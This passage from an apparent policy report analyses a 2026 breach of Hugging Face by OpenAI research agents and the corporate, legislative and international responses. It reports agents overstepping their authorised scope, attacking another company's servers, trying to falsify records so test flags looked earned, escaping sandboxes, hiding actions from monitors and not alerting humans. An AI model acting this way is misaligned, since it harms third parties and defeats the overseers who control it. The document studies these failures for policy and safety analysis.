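OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking for answers online. The investigators' version fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already calculate every flag. They had little use for stolen answers, but they lacked a way to make the flag look honestly earned.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Agents still showed some scruples during the attack. One asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, and another vetoed this as social engineering. A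 search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

These findings are less certain than the dates and the damage. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the attackers, do most of the reading. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not question the main research model. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details, but the investigators report that no redaction mattered to their conclusions except where they flagged it.

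The agreed scope also left out two of the questions policymakers most want answered: whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them to misbehave. METR had proposed that a full inquiry ask both, The Decoder reported. The investigators answered neither, though OpenAI looked into the training question separately.

### A badly built test, or agents that knowingly exceed their scope

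OpenAI calls the breach misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its strongest evidence is that the 198 never-solved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

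Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software it uses with its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. On this reading, OpenAI gave thousands of agents skilled at hacking an unsolvable problem, a shared noticeboard and no supervision, and it should fix its tests.

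Security specialists have a similar view of the break-in itself. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy, so the usual remedies apply, such as isolating whatever runs code and using short-lived credentials. Fortune (2026) went further and said that the AI did not know it was hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious.

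Fortune's July claim now looks wrong, because four weeks later the investigators published reasoning in which agents plainly identified Hugging Face as off limits. Carreira's remark could still be true, since an agent can know it is trespassing without wanting to do damage.

The flaws in the test explain why the agents had the opportunity, but not why nearly every agent that saw it took it. Events outside ExploitGym are better evidence on that question. The agents in May had tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein file, and nobody had asked them to hack anything. In another training exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular date on a site that had no way to set one. It took full control of its machine to change the date, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that as training went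 on, this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common and unauthorised messages between agents became more serious.

OpenAI's evidence therefore suggests that training had strengthened a disposition, which the test then exposed on a large scale. This explanation is less exotic than one in which the model had its own plans, but in one respect it is more worrying, because every developer trains models by rewarding success.

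The explanation that the test was to blame still matters for judging how easily a company can suppress the behaviour. A hundredfold reduction is large, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and the number of bad runs that remain depends on the total number of runs. If one run in ten went wrong under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or a thousand in every million.

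### The breach on a scale of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), sorts incidents into three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers incidents that do some harm but are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but still possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

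To place the boundaries, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works on AI risk, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They use economic damage as a stand-in both for severity and for persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion. It comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted the sum for inflation. Their scale is logarithmic:

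position = 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62. If the stolen data, the investigation and the rebuilding cost $100 million, which is a generous estimate, the breach would score 54. It would have had to cost 14 times as much to cross the $1.4 billion threshold. The scale predates the breach, and its makers say that the boundaries are not exact, but the breach falls in the lowest class, deviation.

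The incident fits the class less well on persistence. Hugging Face expelled the agents within days, but OpenAI was still finding and shutting down copies of the model family on 29 July. Because Stix and colleagues use one dollar figure for both dimensions, their scale cannot register an event that does little financial damage but is hard to stop.

The scale also measures the harm an event did, whereas a warning event matters because of the harm it makes more likely. A near-collision between two airliners does no harm but can still be the most important thing that happens at an airport that year. Calling the breach a deviation is a good answer to anyone who calls it a catastrophe, but it gives little indication of what may come next.

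### How far one incident should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before the incident, that a catastrophe is coming unless somebody takes new measures. Let w be the chance of seeing such an incident if the catastrophe is coming, and f the chance of seeing it if it is not. After the incident, the probability of catastrophe is

(p × w) / (p × w + (1 − p) × f)

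Take p = 5%, w = 0.6 and f = 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to us before July 2026. In 50 of them a catastrophe is coming, and 30 of those 50 have an incident like the breach. In the other 950 no catastrophe is coming, but 285 have the incident anyway. Having seen the incident, we know that we are in one of 315 worlds, and 30 of those end badly:

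30 / 315 = 9.5%

Now leave everything else alone and set f at 0.06. Only 57 of the safe worlds have the incident, and the result is

30 / (30 + 57) = 34%

People who reach these two results can agree on every fact about the breach and on how worried to be beforehand, but they disagree about f, how often such incidents happen in a world where AI turns out to be manageable. Someone who blames the test will set f high, because careless testing of capable hacking systems would produce a break-in sooner or later whether or not AI turns out to be manageable. If f is as high as w, the incident should not change the estimate. Someone who thinks that a controllable system would have stopped when it recognised the limits of its task will set f low and find the same incident alarming. Publishing more details of the break-in does not settle the disagreement, because the missing information is about incidents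 that could have happened and did not.

People also disagree about w. Anyone who thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win should expect few clumsy incidents before a disaster, and so would set w low. If w is 0.2 and f is 0.3, the breach lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.4%.

Counting each damning detail of the breach as separate evidence can overstate the risk, because the details may share a cause. Suppose that each of three facts is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe: the agents recognised that they were out of bounds, they tried to falsify records, and they told no human. If the facts were independent, together they would multiply the odds of catastrophe by eight. But all three could easily follow from training a model to pass tests by any means, and then the right factor may be not much more than two. The number of agents can mislead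 in the same way. Nearly all 700 were copies of one model, and they were reading each other's messages, so their behaviour is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions to break into a company would be.

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. Suppose both groups then saw evidence ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, the same ratio as in the 34% example. The concerned group's estimate would rise to 71% and the sceptics' to 1.2%. Both groups would have updated correctly, yet the gap between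 them in percentage points would have grown.

The institute asked the participants to look together for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Discussion alone moved neither group much, and by the participants' own forecasts, the answer to even a leading question like this would close only about one percentage point of the twenty between the groups. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a clear "yes" could move people further.

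The breach falls short of such a finding. Agents acquired credentials and computing resources that belonged to others, but the investigators do not describe any agent copying its own model to an outside machine. If the forecasters judged themselves correctly, one incident of this size probably won't bring the two sides together, so a government that delays action until they agree will be delaying for a long time.

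### From one case to a rate

The Hugging Face breach is no longer an isolated incident. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported at the end of July that three of Anthropic's models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Another agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails, although it had been given access to them and did not have to break out of anything. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

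These cases weaken the claim that OpenAI's test was an anomaly, but they do not show how common the behaviour is. Companies searched their records much harder after July, so part of the cluster is due to the extra searching. A list of incidents also leaves out the runs in which nothing happened.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has supplied a count that includes them. In its own cyber tests, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2% of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate probably lies between about 4% and 14%. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has since said that AISI's incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

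A rate like this says more than a spectacular case because a spectacular case is compatible with almost any rate. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever start something like the breach. A developer that launches 20,000 agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands, would still have an 86% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

At the same rate, AISI would have had about a 1% chance of finding any bad runs among its 122, and practically no chance of finding ten. The two figures measure different things, since an unsanctioned action may be trivial, unlike a break-in at another company. But AISI's count rules out the possibility that agents hardly ever depart from their instructions in tests of this kind, which the breach alone could not do.

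Developers can also track a rate over time. If a developer changes its training or safeguards and the rate falls from 8% to 1% over a few hundred runs, something has improved. After a single incident, a month without another may mean only that nobody was looking. But a rate may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. AISI's 8% comes from tests of hacking, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate from an agent that books travel.

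In the Hugging Face breach, more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, but only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. Outsiders can't calculate the share that found it more precisely, because OpenAI withheld the number of agents it had launched as confidential business information.

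## Whether incidents lead to action: nuclear accidents, the ozone hole, COVID-19 and 2026

Hanson's argument for waiting requires people to act on a warning when it comes. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted him eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. At that point, senators in both parties expected none of the AI bills before them to advance. Either the breach was too small a shock to make Congress act, or a shock is not enough by itself.

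### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments act when they do in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in Washington, and concluded that problems, solutions and politics mostly develop separately. A disaster or a bad statistic makes people notice a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics change for separate reasons, such as an election or a shift in the public mood.

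Major change becomes likely when, at the same time, officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and politicians stand to gain by adopting it. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly because attention moves on, so a proposal that hasn't been drafted when one opens will usually come too late.

An incident supplies only the problem. Thomas Birkland studied this part of the process in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called them focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He found that such events can push a subject up the agenda in Congress, but that the result depends heavily on whether an organised group of experts and advocates is there to use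 them.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Few of the law's ideas came from the spill, but the spill ended the deadlock over them.

Kingdon's account is hard to refute, because after any law passes one can say the policy window must have been open. It is more useful for deciding what to prepare than for predicting which incident will matter.

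### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, cooling failed in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators' mistakes made the failure worse, and part of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and an attempt to cover it up, had opened 12 days earlier.

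The domestic response was substantial. A presidential commission investigated, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules on operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment that people must operate under stress. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and lets them compare results.

The accident did not lead to a treaty. The radiation had stayed in the United States, which could fix the faults by itself. Other governments studied the accident, and some changed their own procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthened its voluntary programmes and from 1982 sent teams of experts to plants whose governments invited them.

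Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until two days later, when workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected abnormal radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 after 1990. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident and the other arranging assistance.

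They probably could not have done this so quickly without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to decide whether a Western government or the Soviet government would host the talks. The agency employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. It had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, so the drafters could start from existing text.

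The conventions also required fairly little. A country had to report an accident, but it did not have to make its reactors safer. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on plant safety until 1994, eight years after the explosion. Chernobyl is good evidence that a shock can quickly produce rules about communication, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for rules about the dangerous technology.

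The Fukushima accident of March 2011 was given the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had been, and the IAEA could again organise a response. This time governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Much less of the harm fell on other countries, and states already had a duty to notify each other of accidents, so a new treaty had less to add. Individual governments reacted more strongly. Germany set dates for closing all its reactors, and Japan shut down its own.

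### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990 levels.

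The treaty came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole but 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and people had used those years to prepare. The United Nations Environment Programme had built the negotiating framework. Negotiators had a design that began with modest limits, tightened them later, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes and came to support controls. Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade a US administration that generally disliked regulation to support the treaty. The discovery of the hole made the problem urgent when a solution and the political support for it were nearly in place.

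COVID-19 did far more harm than the other events but led to a slower and weaker agreement. Earlier outbreaks had already served as warnings. After SARS in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one in 2025. The treaty gives nobody the power to enforce it, the United States is not part of it, and the negotiators left open how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits. Scientists cooperated well during the pandemic, sharing genetic data and developing vaccines quickly, but governments cooperated less well, and rich countries secured far more than their share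 of the doses.

The WHO had members, expertise and experience, so the lack of an institution cannot explain this. Two other differences from Chernobyl seem more important. Governments disputed whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, and the United States and China, whose cooperation mattered most, were already rivals.

### Five conditions, and how much five cases can prove

These cases suggest five conditions under which a warning event leads to an international agreement: an institution can bring governments together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments have compatible interests, and someone has a solution ready. The table gives a rough assessment of each case.

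| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Compatible interests | Little need to cooperate | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Solution ready | Mainly domestic | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| New binding agreement | None | Within 5 months | About 2 years after the discovery | Over 3 years after talks were agreed | None |

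The table is less conclusive than it looks. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. All five conditions were present in both clear successes, so we cannot tell which were necessary. Perhaps a ready solution and compatible interests would have been enough.

In hindsight, people who know that the Montreal Protocol succeeded also tend to describe the politics of 1987 as favourable, although people at the time did not know that the Reagan administration would support it. The cases here were chosen because they are well documented and often come up in discussions of AI, whereas a random sample of industrial accidents would include many that were forgotten because nothing followed. Governments also agreed the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without any major disaster, so a shock isn't always needed.

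The cases show that a worse disaster does not necessarily bring a stronger response. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to a weaker agreement than the ozone hole, even though politicians could name almost no one the ozone hole had killed. The cases also give fairly good support for preparation, because in both successes specific documents, organisations and substitutes existed beforehand. But an agreement between governments is only one kind of response. Three Mile Island did not lead to one, yet it changed how Americans run nuclear plants.

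### OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies responded first in 2026, since a company can stop its own work without permission. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after the escape. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet again, and OpenAI paused a second time. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access and fixing several flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

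During the second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. These were the main technical failures of July, and they were still possible more than two months later. OpenAI also reported that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

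Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had investigated the breach, reported in October that a pilot review had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

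Anthropic also paused some of its work, and OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release is a more convincing sign of concern than an 11-day pause because the company loses revenue. The breach changed what OpenAI did, but it gave nobody outside the company the authority to make it stop. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs were good enough to start again.

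### Congress, the White House and the November election

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the AI safety bills its members introduced after the breach. The table lists the main ones and two older bills. Its sources are Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

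| Bill | Main sponsors | Introduced | Purpose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Ability to shut systems down | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 2026, after a June draft | Audits and incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | 3 September 2026 | Security standards for agents | Not enacted |
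| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | September 2026 | Shutdown mechanism | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | September 2026 | Ban on AI far beyond human ability | Not enacted |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | By 1 October 2026 | Liability for hacking by agents | Not enacted |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | 27 April 2026 | Package of more than 20 earlier proposals | No committee markup |
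| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Obernolte (R), with Lieu (D) | May 2025 | Protection for employees who report dangers | No committee markup |

The Emergency Button Act came closest to quick passage. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, so the episode does not show how a majority would have voted. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

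The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

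In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals but lacked favourable politics. The election of 3 November partly changed the politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, will join the House Democratic leadership, but he wants to pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

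The majorities are large but not large enough to govern alone. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, as Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalled. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate:

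290 − 259 = 31

67 − 56 = 11

A bill would therefore need substantial Republican support or the president's signature. Several of the bills have Republican sponsors, but the parties have not agreed whether federal rules should override state laws. This question has already divided Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would bar states from adding certain obligations. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte has not accepted the change, Lau and colleagues note.

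More than two dozen House members from both parties have also begun to prepare for incidents by forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress on its response. It is small and cannot compel evidence, but it might shorten the time between an incident and an informed proposal.

It is too early to say that the breach failed to make Congress act. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and 17 months from July 2026 is December 2027. But Congress has shown that it can act on AI sooner when other conditions are right. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that three bills restricting sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them were close to passing as part of the annual defence package.

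A year earlier Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, but support for the company in Washington then fell. Legislators already had drafts that they had worked on for months, and the defence package has passed every year for half a century. The AI safety bills have no agreed text and no must-pass bill to carry them.

### States, Europe and the US–China channel

California responded under existing law. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the breach and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He sued on 16 November under the state's law against unfair business practices and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged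 misconduct.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also asks for $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be only

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

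for each defendant. A court could count violations differently, but the order to change practices would probably matter more than the fine. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same challenge and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. No court has ruled on any of this.

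In June, a month before the breach, the federal government had also used an existing power. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials who already have a usable power can evidently act within weeks, even if that power was designed for something else and suits the case poorly.

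Most of the state and European rules that bear on loss of control came before the breach, including California's Senate Bill 53, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice. The breach may still affect how strictly officials apply them. More state laws may follow, since Democrats gained six governorships in November and now hold 30.

Internationally, the breach meets only some of the five conditions. Its cause is clear, but mainly because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was fighting. Some harm crossed borders, since OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal. But no international body has the role in AI that the IAEA had in nuclear power in 1986, and the two leading countries are competing for the technology.

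At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and it was due to meet by November. A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure during a test, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* makes this argument and lists what was still missing in mid-November, including a definition of an incident and a decision about who would answer at each end.

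Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

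The AI channel is a smaller step than the Chernobyl conventions, which were binding and defined what countries had to report. A closer precedent may be the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It was a modest step between two rivals, and broader arms control agreements followed over the next decade. Whether the AI channel leads to broader agreements depends partly on whether the parties settle the missing definitions.

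### What the breach caused

The breach caused a measure if, without the breach, the measure would not have happened or would have happened later. The link is strongest for OpenAI's August pause and California's investigation, because both addressed the breach directly and began soon afterwards. It is fairly strong for the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Sabin presented as a response to the breach and other incidents involving agents (*A new House bill tackles AI agent security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

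Work on several other measures began before OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act was already in draft, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI wants the new Congress to pass, came before the breach itself. The breach gave these proposals an example and more attention, as the *Exxon Valdez* did for oil-spill liability. That effect may have been large, but it would have been smaller if nobody had already written the proposals.

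The election is harder to attribute. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters gave AI and data centres heavy weight in choosing a candidate, and Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI.

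Other evidence suggests that data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, mattered a great deal. Voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. No AI safety bill has had a comparable vote. Some of the new majority's interest in AI may therefore lead to rules about power and water, which would not help keep an agent inside its test environment.

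The polls about safety also need to be read with care. In September AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast". A single poll taken after the breach cannot show that the breach changed anyone's mind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for several of the bills in Congress, reported that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, but it is easy to say yes to safety when the question mentions no drawbacks. Neither result shows how many people would accept slower or more expensive AI services in exchange for stronger controls.

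### Hurried rules and the lesson of Three Mile Island

A government can also respond to a shock too strongly, or aim at the wrong target. Critics of regulation often cite Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody, but they blame the reaction to it for ending the growth of American nuclear power and depriving the country of a large source of clean electricity. Utilities cancelled 51 reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012.

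But utilities had already cancelled about 40 planned reactors between 1973 and the accident, mainly because the oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity. That is roughly seven a year before the accident and ten a year afterwards:

40 / 6 ≈ 7

51 / 5 ≈ 10

The most defensible conclusion is that the response to the accident worsened a decline that had begun six years earlier, by an amount that people still dispute. New safety rules raised costs, especially for plants that were already under construction and had to change their designs. But high interest rates and a recession in the early 1980s also made reactors harder to finance, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to the accident.

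Japan's response to Fukushima is a clearer case of a precaution that did harm. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that after Japan closed its reactors and replaced them with fossil fuels, electricity became more expensive, people heated their homes less, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates that the higher prices killed more people than the accident itself. This comparison leaves out any further accident that the shutdown may have prevented, but it shows why it is important to estimate the harms of a safety measure.

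So far the United States has not overreacted to the AI incidents of 2026, at least in law. But the bills contain mistakes in coverage that a rushed vote would have made law. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, Broadband Breakfast points out, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an unreleased model. If Congress had passed the bill in July in response to that breach, the law might not have applied to the next one like it.

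Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, criticises the focus on kill switches. Giella reports that he thinks legislators should require monitoring, and that he argues AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. The breach supports his call for monitoring better than his claim about what AI systems can do. OpenAI noticed the breach too late for a shutdown switch to have helped, but agents did take control of another company's servers.

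## Calculating what waiting costs

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed an AI safety law in response to the Hugging Face breach. That delay is a mistake if the risk of losing the chance to prevent the harm outweighs what legislators gain by waiting, mainly information and money. We can compare the two with a small model. Its inputs are guesses, but working through it shows which guesses affect the answer.

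### Option value and irreversible harm

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to build on wilderness that nobody could restore afterward.

Suppose that a council can drain a marsh and sell the land for $100 million. A survey due next year will show either that the marsh protects the town from floods and is worth $160 million, or that it is worth only $20 million. Both results are equally likely, so the marsh is worth $90 million on average, and a council that had to decide today would drain it. A council that waits can keep the marsh if the survey favours it and drain it otherwise:

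(160 + 100) / 2 = $130 million

Ignoring the year's delay, the survey is worth $30 million to a council before it drains its marsh and nothing afterwards.

The argument favors delaying whichever step can't be undone, but in AI policy people disagree about which step that is. Hanson worries about regulation that becomes permanent, and the OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the harm it prevents. But publishing a model's weights and permanently losing control of a system are also irreversible. A legislature that postpones a precaution saves money but lets the developer go ahead, so by the time it has the information, it may no longer be able to prevent the harm.

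Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information arrives regardless of what is decided. The council, for example, gets its survey whether or not it drains the marsh. But some information about AI comes only from building and running systems, so stopping development could also stop us from getting that information.

The choice between waiting and acting early also depends on speed. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through it for climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

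### A model with two options

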